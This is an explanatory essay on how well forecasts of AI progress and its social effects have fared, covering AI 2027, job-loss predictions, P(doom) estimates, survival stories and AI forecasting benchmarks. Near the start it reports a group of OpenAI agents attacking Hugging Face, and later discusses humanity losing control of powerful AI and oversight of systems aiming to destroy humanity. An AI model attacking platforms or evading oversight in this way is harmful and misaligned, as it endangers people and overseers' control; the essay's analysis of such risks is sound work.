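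A forecaster could have expected something like this, because automatic selling had also contributed to the stock market crash of 1987. Predicting the day or the size of the fall would have been much harder. Testing the fund's program on its own would not have helped, since the danger came from how other traders responded to it. Groups of more capable systems can also surprise their makers. According to a report OpenAI published in August 2026, a large group of its AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which the company had not foreseen. To predict the effects of millions of AI systems, forecasters will need evidence about how such systems behave together, which tests of one model at a time don't provide.

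## How have forecasts of AI's social effects turned out so far?

People have been making forecasts about AI since the 1950s, and the target dates of many of those forecasts have passed. Most of the forecasts that can be scored are about AI capabilities, fewer are about how firms would use AI, and fewer still are about jobs or public opinion.

### Capability forecasts

In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later analysed 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level. Sarma and colleagues report that these forecasters tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing, and that experts' predictions resembled both those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. The sample is small, and most of the forecasters were guessing informally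 about a vaguely defined machine. They had no series of measurements to extend, unlike Russell and Norvig, who had one for chess.

In the 2020s, forecasters underestimated AI's scores on particular tests more often than they overestimated them. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition problems. The forecasters expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022, but it solved 50%. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two companies reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. On that one question, the superforecasters' Brier score (lower is better) was about 0.95 and the specialists' was about 0.84. A forecast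 of 50% would have scored 0.25.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In 2026 it wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the panel's members expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier.

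The most complete record for a single year is a survey that asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the outcomes. The respondents found the survey through social media and a newsletter, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research (1.1, against an actual 1.13) and a set of very hard mathematics problems (40%, against 40.7%). They were too low on simple computer tasks (60%, against 72.6%) and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems (62%, against 82%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults (88%, against 81%).

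That last miss may be weak evidence about programming ability. OpenAI later audited 138 of the test's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported that at least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that reject correct solutions. A forecast of 88% may therefore have been higher than a model could honestly score.

Errors grow when a forecast compounds them over many years. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to match a human brain, and her median date for AGI was around 2050. Scott Alexander's retrospective on her model, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that her estimates of companies' spending and the price of computing were close. But she had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about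 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% multiplies it by 243. Cotra had based her figure mainly on one paper about an easy image-recognition task, and had said it was the estimate she trusted least. She came third among the 421 people in the survey, so even someone skilled at one-year forecasts can make this kind of error.

### Grading "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the main event was already 2028, his co-authors' medians were later, and readers could treat the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed. Progress slower than the story is therefore roughly what Kokotajlo and his co-authors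 expected.

In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 by dividing the actual pace of change in each quantity by the predicted pace. It put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had the leading AI company reaching a value of $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication, but OpenAI took six months, reaching it in October. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year for OpenAI against $18 billion. The scenario also gave its leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the real lead seems to have been two months at most.

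The grade depends heavily on the averaging method. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. But seven of them concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. To its credit, AI Futures Project averaged within each category first, so that computing would not dominate, and got a lower grade of between 58% and 66%.

The group also benefited from grading one prediction against a typical run of its model instead of the graph it had published, which contained an error. The prediction was about the length of programming task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed, but 104% as fast as in the model run. An outside grader might have insisted on using the graph, since that was what readers saw.

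By August 2026, AI progress had moved closer to the "AI 2027" scenario, reaching 70–90% of the predicted pace according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, then estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that these estimates would put the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of the scenario. This comparison covers only one quantity, and METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace would not surprise it. A figure near the bottom of that range would probably eliminate the lead.

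The group's expected dates have moved back and forth with the evidence. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo moved his from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median for a system that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the whole group expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of that at somewhat under 50% and thinks many people are only now making revisions they should have made months ago. Forecasters should revise when they learn something, but dates that move by two or three years in each direction within about a year are very sensitive to the latest measurement, and anyone planning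 around them should expect them to move again.

These results provide little evidence about social effects. The published grades cover 2025, and most of the social changes in the story happen later, including turmoil in the job market for junior programmers in late 2026.

### Two famous forecasts about jobs

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged 70 occupations by hand. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on the skills each required. By 2025, the United States had over 20 million more jobs than in 2013.

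That comparison is unfair because the 47% described jobs that machines could technically do, though many readers took it as a forecast of unemployment. Even as a forecast of capability, its record is mixed. The model gave accountants a 94% chance of being automatable and software developers about 4%, yet programming is now among the work AI does best. The estimate also depended on the method. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and two colleagues looked at the tasks within each job instead of treating an occupation as a unit, and put the share of jobs at high risk in rich countries at 9%.

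In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously read scans better than they did within five years, or possibly ten. Both deadlines have passed. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts, and the Mayo Clinic employed about 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

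AI now matches specialists on some kinds of scan. But radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for diagnoses. Hospitals also order more scans when reading them gets easier. Hinton wrongly assumed that if AI could read scans, it would replace radiologists. His defence about timing is hard to assess because a forecast with no deadline can't be proved wrong.

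A similar forecast is still unresolved. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise American unemployment to 10–20%.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Forecasting the effect of AI on work is harder when people cannot tell what the effect already is. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without access to AI tools. Beforehand, the programmers expected the tools to cut the time needed by 24%. Economists who read about the experiment predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI, and afterwards the programmers still believed it had made them 20% faster.

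Because the trial had so few participants, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. These programmers also knew their own software extremely well, so AI had less to add. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI slowed programmers in general, but it does show that users can report that AI sped them up when it actually slowed them down, and that two groups of experts with very different training made the same mistake.

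METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, although both estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. Such an experiment becomes harder to run as the tools become more useful. Some programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI on half their tasks, and others held back the tasks where they most wanted its help, so METR thought the real gains were probably larger.

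AI Futures Project explains that "AI 2027" overstated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025 because METR had not yet published its first trial. The group now also tracks surveys, including one in which the median estimate from Anthropic's technical staff was that AI doubled their coding speed. Self-reports of this kind were very misleading in the trial, though the newer tools are much better.

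Faster work may not produce proportionately more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A forecast based on lines of code would therefore predict a much bigger effect than one based on the number of programs people use.

### Measured effects on employment and business

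The most-discussed evidence on jobs comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who study the records of a large American payroll company. In August 2026 they reported no widespread displacement of workers, but found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

The gap opened after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which is consistent with AI as the cause but also with other explanations. Interest rates rose sharply that year, and technology companies stopped the heavy hiring they had done during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues try to exclude such causes by comparing workers within the same firm. This accounts for firms that cut all their hiring, but not for firms that would have cut junior programming jobs even without AI. Sarma and colleagues report minimal effects up to early 2024 in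 Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard could link workers' use of AI to official pay records. The Danish data end before the best coding tools appeared, so both results may be right.

Adoption is growing steadily. On the same US Census question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months in 2025 and 2026. If it kept rising by four points every eight months, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years. A McKinsey survey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents in 2026, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%.

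AI developers' revenue has grown much faster than people expected. The 421 respondents in the 2025 survey thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the total was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI attributes part of the error to the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it actually grew almost fivefold. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

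The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### Do the errors run in opposite directions?

Many people say that forecasters underestimate AI's future capabilities and overestimate its effects on society, or at least how soon those effects will arrive. The table compares some of the forecasts with the outcomes.

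| Stage | Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Machines able to do any work a man can do by 1985 (Simon) | 1965 | Did not happen |
| Capability | 13% on MATH by mid-2022 (Steinhardt's forecasters) | 2021 | 50% |
| Capability | 2.3% chance of a mathematics gold medal by 2025 (superforecasters) | 2022 | Happened in 2025 |
| Capability | 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | About the start of 2025 | 82% |
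| Capability | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 ("AI 2027") | April 2025 | 74.5% |
| Deployment | AI to outdo radiologists in five to ten years, so stop training them (Hinton) | 2016 | AI matches them on some scans; more training posts |
| Deployment | $16 billion revenue for three AI companies (Epoch AI) | About the start of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Deployment | AI cuts programmers' time by 39% (economists, for METR) | 2025 | Time rose 19% |
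| Social effect | 47% of US jobs at high risk in a decade or two (Frey and Osborne) | 2013 | Total employment rose; period not over |
| Social effect | 2% of Americans name technology as the top problem (Epoch AI) | About the start of 2025 | About 0.6% |
| Social effect | Half of entry-level office jobs gone in one to five years (Amodei) | 2025 | Open until 2030 |

The pattern exists, but some capability and deployment forecasts don't fit it. Simon and many others expected human-level machines far too early, and "AI 2027" was too optimistic about SWE-bench scores. Revenue, which depends on customers paying, exceeded even enthusiasts' expectations. The pattern fits forecasts of test scores since about 2021 and the best-known predictions about jobs better than it fits the whole record.

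A table like this can't establish such a pattern, because someone chose which forecasts to include. Suppose there were 20 forecasts about capability and 20 about social effects, and half of each group were too high and half too low. A writer could pick the ten capability forecasts that were too low and the ten social forecasts that were too high. Every row would be accurate, but the table would show a pattern that doesn't exist in the full set. People repeat Hinton's forecast because it failed so clearly, while hardly anyone remembers a correct guess that radiology would change slowly.

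The forecasters also differ between the groups. Many of the underestimates of capability came from generalists, whereas Hinton and Amodei are AI researchers talking about other people's jobs. Perhaps generalists make more cautious forecasts than technologists on any subject. The 2025 survey reduces this problem because the same people answered every question. They predicted most test scores well, but their forecasts were much too low for revenue and much too high for public concern. This is some evidence that social effects are harder to forecast than capability, but not that the errors have a consistent direction.

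Complete lists of forecasts are more informative than famous examples. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 of the forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. These grades are its own, and its calibration can't be measured because it attaches no probabilities to its forecasts. The 48% success rate is also hard to judge without knowing how bold the forecasts were.

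A record of forecasts compiled today also contains many results on AI capabilities and few on social effects, because test scores arrive within months while changes in employment can take a decade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected AGI by 2027. Three are on track, one is wrong, two are open and two are too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade, which concerned the AI market more than what any model could do. We cannot yet tell whether large effects on jobs are late or will never come.

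### Why RAND trusts compute trends more than economic forecasts

Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence about the path to AGI. They give high ratings to trends in computing power, to capital investment, and to the general shift in experts' forecasts towards earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the continued improvement of AI with scale, and low ratings to forecasts of specific dates and of economic impact.

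The ratings measure how consistent and independent each kind of evidence is, not its accuracy. Computing power rates well because researchers can count chips and estimate the size of training runs from public information. The amount used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Economic forecasts rate poorly because the disciplines disagree and nobody knows how fast AI will spread through the economy. The disagreement is a weaker reason than it looks, because economists and computer scientists could agree on a growth figure and all be wrong.

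The record so far still supports the ordering. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing, and the computing forecasts in "AI 2027" were mostly on schedule. One possible exception is the size of the largest training run, which companies no longer disclose. But an accurate forecast of computing power doesn't ensure accurate forecasts of what depends on it. Cotra badly underestimated how much capability the spending would produce. To forecast wages, she would also have needed to know how employers would use that capability.

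Economic forecasts are hard to improve because the results are so noisy. Suppose AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which normally varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the years are independent, the standard error of average growth after *n* years is 1.5/√*n*. For the AI effect to be twice that error, √*n* must be 10, so economists would need 100 years of data to detect it, whereas a fourfold annual rise in computing power is obvious after one year.

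Forecasts of narrower measures can be checked sooner. Epoch AI suggests that its respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer, and it recommends collecting more. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) began collecting such data in June. Payroll records already show each month how many young people work in occupations exposed to AI, so economists could publish forecasts of that number now and score them next year.

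## How much can an expert's probability of catastrophe tell us?

Many AI researchers estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, which they call P(doom). Economists can check a forecast of young people's employment within a year, but if a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* reports that P(doom) is about 95–100% for Yudkowsky, 10–20% for Hinton and 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen, and averages about 14% among AI researchers who answered surveys. The spread matters more because we can't tell which estimates rest on good evidence.

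### Three ways to justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they can examine, and that a bare probability isn't one. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

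An inductive estimate starts from a reference class of similar past cases. Choosing a different class might change an insurer's estimate of a driver's risk by 20%, which is a small enough difference for insurance. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these precedents bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

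A deductive estimate comes from a model of how the event would happen. Asteroids are the rare case where this works for extinction. Astronomers know how often small asteroids hit the Earth, and they can extend the relation between size and frequency to impacts larger than any that people have seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Estimates like Cotra's of the computing power AGI would need don't show whether people would lose control of it.

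That leaves subjective estimates, in which the forecaster gives a judgement without showing how she reached it. She may ask people to trust her because of her record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor respond by imagining a forecaster who has predicted elections very accurately and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We wouldn't believe her, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

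This is a strong argument against treating 3% as if it were an insurer's figure, but a weaker one for any particular policy. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader objected that this claim depends on the same unknowns. Their account of bias covers only reasons for overestimating the risk. They suggest that people become AI researchers because they already think AI is powerful, and that worries about extinction lead people to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons for underestimating the risk but leave them out because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is a position about what governments owe their citizens, and it gives no reason to think the risk is small.

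### Probability as a degree of belief

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that everyone makes claims about unprecedented events, and that numbers are clearer than phrases such as "very unlikely", which people interpret differently. She added that forecasts of unusual events can be useful. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their forecast rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, while some commentators still predicted no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. But forecasters could watch the troops gather, and they learned the answer within weeks.

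Hickman's reply relies on the Bayesian view of probability, in which a probability measures how strongly someone believes something given the evidence. A person who gives an event a 3% chance would regard £3 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it happens. This definition doesn't depend on frequencies, so it makes sense to give a probability to something that can happen only once. The main requirement is that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another.

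Inconsistencies between probabilities are easy to miss. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. To be consistent with that total, the estimate after the attack could be at most one in 10,000. Anyone who expects to be far more worried after a fairly plausible event should therefore be somewhat more worried now.

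The Cosmos Institute essay *Not Even Wrong* argues that consistency is still not enough. One person can consistently say 50% and another 95%, and no observation will show which of them is right. The essay concludes that a claim tells us nothing about the world if it can't be wrong about it. It also cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the problem of choosing a reference class affects degrees of belief as well as frequencies.

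An expert's probability of AI catastrophe can be informative even though a single outcome can't refute it. The same is true of a doctor's estimate that a patient has a 30% chance of recovery, which is useful to the family if the doctor has treated many similar people. The evidence about AI catastrophe is much thinner, and we don't know whose judgement to trust. We can still infer from a well-informed researcher's estimate of 10% that she has looked at the arguments and doesn't find them negligible, but not that the right figure is 10% rather than 1%.

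### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful attempt to improve on individual guesses was a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and several colleagues ran from June to October 2022. In March that year, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters wait a long time to learn how accurate they were and few short-term outcomes are good substitutes for the long-term ones. The 2022 tournament included changes meant to reduce these problems.

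The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations. For questions about the distant future, they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. The idea is that careful people tend to converge on the truth, so the best way to predict their forecasts is to look for the truth oneself. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works when there is little evidence to find, since people may just guess what the group believes.

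The table gives the participants' estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The organisers counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the group gave less than | 0.25% | almost 0% |
| Median | 3% | 0.38% |
| A quarter of the group gave more than | 12% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups were closer on other dangers, especially nuclear war.

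Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about what AGI would do once it existed, rather than when it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, both groups estimated the risk assuming AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The researchers find this puzzling if participants weighed the evidence as good Bayesians would, but less so if participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, knowing that nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support of the second explanation, they found that the participants most worried about AI made unusually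 extreme forecasts over the long range but not over the short range. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary reasons. They had to argue in written comments, often waited more than a week for a reply, and thought many of the other participants' notes were hasty. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A better format might have changed more minds, but the participants would still have lacked the missing evidence.

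The experts may also be unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Small changes in a question's wording may also affect the estimates. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and one in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples. The effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities and had longer to think, but the tournament didn't measure it.

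### What the first results showed

By September 2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

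Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results on three tests of language models and the mathematics gold medal, while experts had given 24.6%. Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

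The AI results are limited evidence against the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk. The superforecasters were too slow to expect capable AI, but even when they assumed AGI by 2070, they gave extinction only a 1% chance. The resolved questions did not test whether capable AI would kill people. Accuracy on these questions also had close to zero correlation with views of the long-term risk, so finding the best short-term forecasters and adopting their P(doom) would not give a clear answer.

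### Why a track record can't settle a small probability

More questions about AI benchmarks would not solve the problem, because small probabilities are hard to test even with a long series of similar events. Suppose 100 civilisations each face a 3% risk of extinction from AI, independently of one another. The chance that they all survive is:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048, or about 5%

If the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is right, all 100 civilisations would survive about 68% of the time. Seeing all 100 survive would therefore favour that figure over 3% by about 14 to 1, which is good evidence but not proof. But we can observe only one civilisation. If it survives until 2100, that will favour the lower figure by 0.9962 to 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. Someone who now thinks the two figures equally likely to be right would then give the lower one a 50.7% chance.

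Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody could tell from a forecaster's general record whether they exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. One always reports it. The other does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If events of all probabilities are equally common, they calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

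The trillion is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the questions outweigh the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%. So researchers could find out who exaggerates rare risks by asking about many of them, such as bank failures or earthquakes in particular places. But they still couldn't be sure that someone who is accurate about earthquakes is also accurate about AI.

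Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range. But her best report is her average. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, she should say about 5%. That is much closer to the high end, but it isn't an exaggeration, because 5% is also the probability she should use when deciding what to do.

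### Survival stories

Some philosophers try to make P(doom) easier to examine by dividing it into parts. The usual method lists everything that would have to happen for AI to destroy humanity and multiplies the probabilities. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn this round and ask how humanity might survive. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each of their four survival stories makes one of the premises false:

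- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

If these are the only ways to survive, doom requires all four to fail:

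P(doom) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given that 1 did) × P(3 fails, given 1 and 2) × P(4 fails, given 1, 2 and 3)

The conditions matter because one failure can make another more likely. For example, if no technical obstacle appears and nobody bans the research, developers may have less time to work on alignment. Someone who gives each of the four stories a 50% chance of failing gets 0.5⁴, or about 6%, while someone who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The method helps people find where they disagree, though it doesn't resolve the disagreement. Two people with very different totals might discover that they agree about technical obstacles and disagree only about oversight.

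It also makes optimism somewhat harder to justify. Suppose a person thinks each story is equally likely to fail once the earlier ones have failed. To put the probability of catastrophe below 1%, she must give each story less than a 32% chance of failing. She would need to be fairly confident that a ban would work if the science allowed powerful AI, that alignment would work if the ban failed, and that oversight would work if alignment failed.

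These totals aren't comparable with the tournament's. Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment* that the method covers the next few thousand years, while the tournament's forecasts ran only to 2100. A person could accept both the superforecasters' 0.38% for this century and a 6% risk over the longer period without contradiction.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may leave out other ways to survive. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some hostile to people, where none can take over because the others would stop it. In this world, AI has not stopped improving, the hostile systems are not aligned, and people are not overseeing them. Cappelen and colleagues count such cases as a form of oversight. Dung replies that, whatever the label, people who forget these cases will overestimate the chance that oversight fails. If rivalry among AI systems were a fifth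 story with a 50% chance of failing, the 6% estimate would fall to 3%.

Adding a final story called "everything else" would make the list complete, but nobody could estimate its probability without knowing what it included. Dung instead proposes using both methods. A list of routes to survival gives an upper limit on the risk and a list of routes to destruction gives a lower limit, because both lists tend to leave some routes out. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This is a sensible check, but the limits are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. Joe Carlsmith's report multiplied the probabilities of six steps towards catastrophe and got about 5% by 2070. Combined with an upper limit of 66%, that would leave most of the dispute unresolved, even if both figures covered the same period.

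### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence a person has for it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) recommends measures that do. He distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing how a die will land, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on its faces, and thinks ignorance is the main problem in estimating catastrophic risk from AI.

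His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. You can then give three different answers about rolling a star:

- **Belief**, the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6, because you know of one star.
- **Plausibility**, what remains after removing the evidence against it, is 4/6, because only two faces are certainly not stars.
- **Probability** is 1/3 if you assume that the hidden faces are like the ones you have seen.

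The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of faces you haven't seen. If you saw all six faces, the three answers would be the same.

Lohn applies this to a follow-up study in which a group worried about AI gave extinction by 2100 a 25% chance and a sceptical group gave it 0.1%. He asks experts to divide 100% between evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The probability is then the share for catastrophe divided by the combined shares for and against. The table shows, with invented numbers, one way the two groups could have reached their answers.

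| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Worried | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

The probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but both groups have the same 0.05% Belief in catastrophe. On these numbers, they disagree only about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is. The real groups probably differed in Belief as well. Lohn reports that the worried group was impressed by cases where more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

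The result also depends on the rule used to turn evidence into a probability. Another common rule splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The same entries would then give the sceptics 25% and the worried group 50%, so their disagreement would shrink from 250-fold to twofold. We know that exactly half of the die's faces are hidden, but nobody knows what share of the relevant evidence about AI is missing, so an expert who reports 99.8% ignorance is guessing at that figure too.

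Lohn accepts that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and that the rules for combining their answers can give strange results. In one calculation, two independent experts have 15% and 20% Belief in catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each adds to the case for catastrophe. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. An analyst who had asked each expert only for a probability wouldn't know which of these results to use. This is a good reason to follow Lohn's simplest recommendation and ask every expert who gives a probability how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe.

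## Can AI systems make the forecasts that people cannot?

A more capable forecaster might be able to give a reliable probability of catastrophe even if experts can't. AI systems now forecast elections, prices and conflicts about as well as very good human forecasters, at least when forecasting a few months ahead. It is much harder to test whether their skill extends to the effects of superintelligence.

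### How well AI systems forecast now

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, tests AI systems with questions about events that haven't happened yet. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, and half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above them on market questions.

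The comparison is indirect. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions have resolved. The newest AI systems answered different questions. To compare scores on market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's own error:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price

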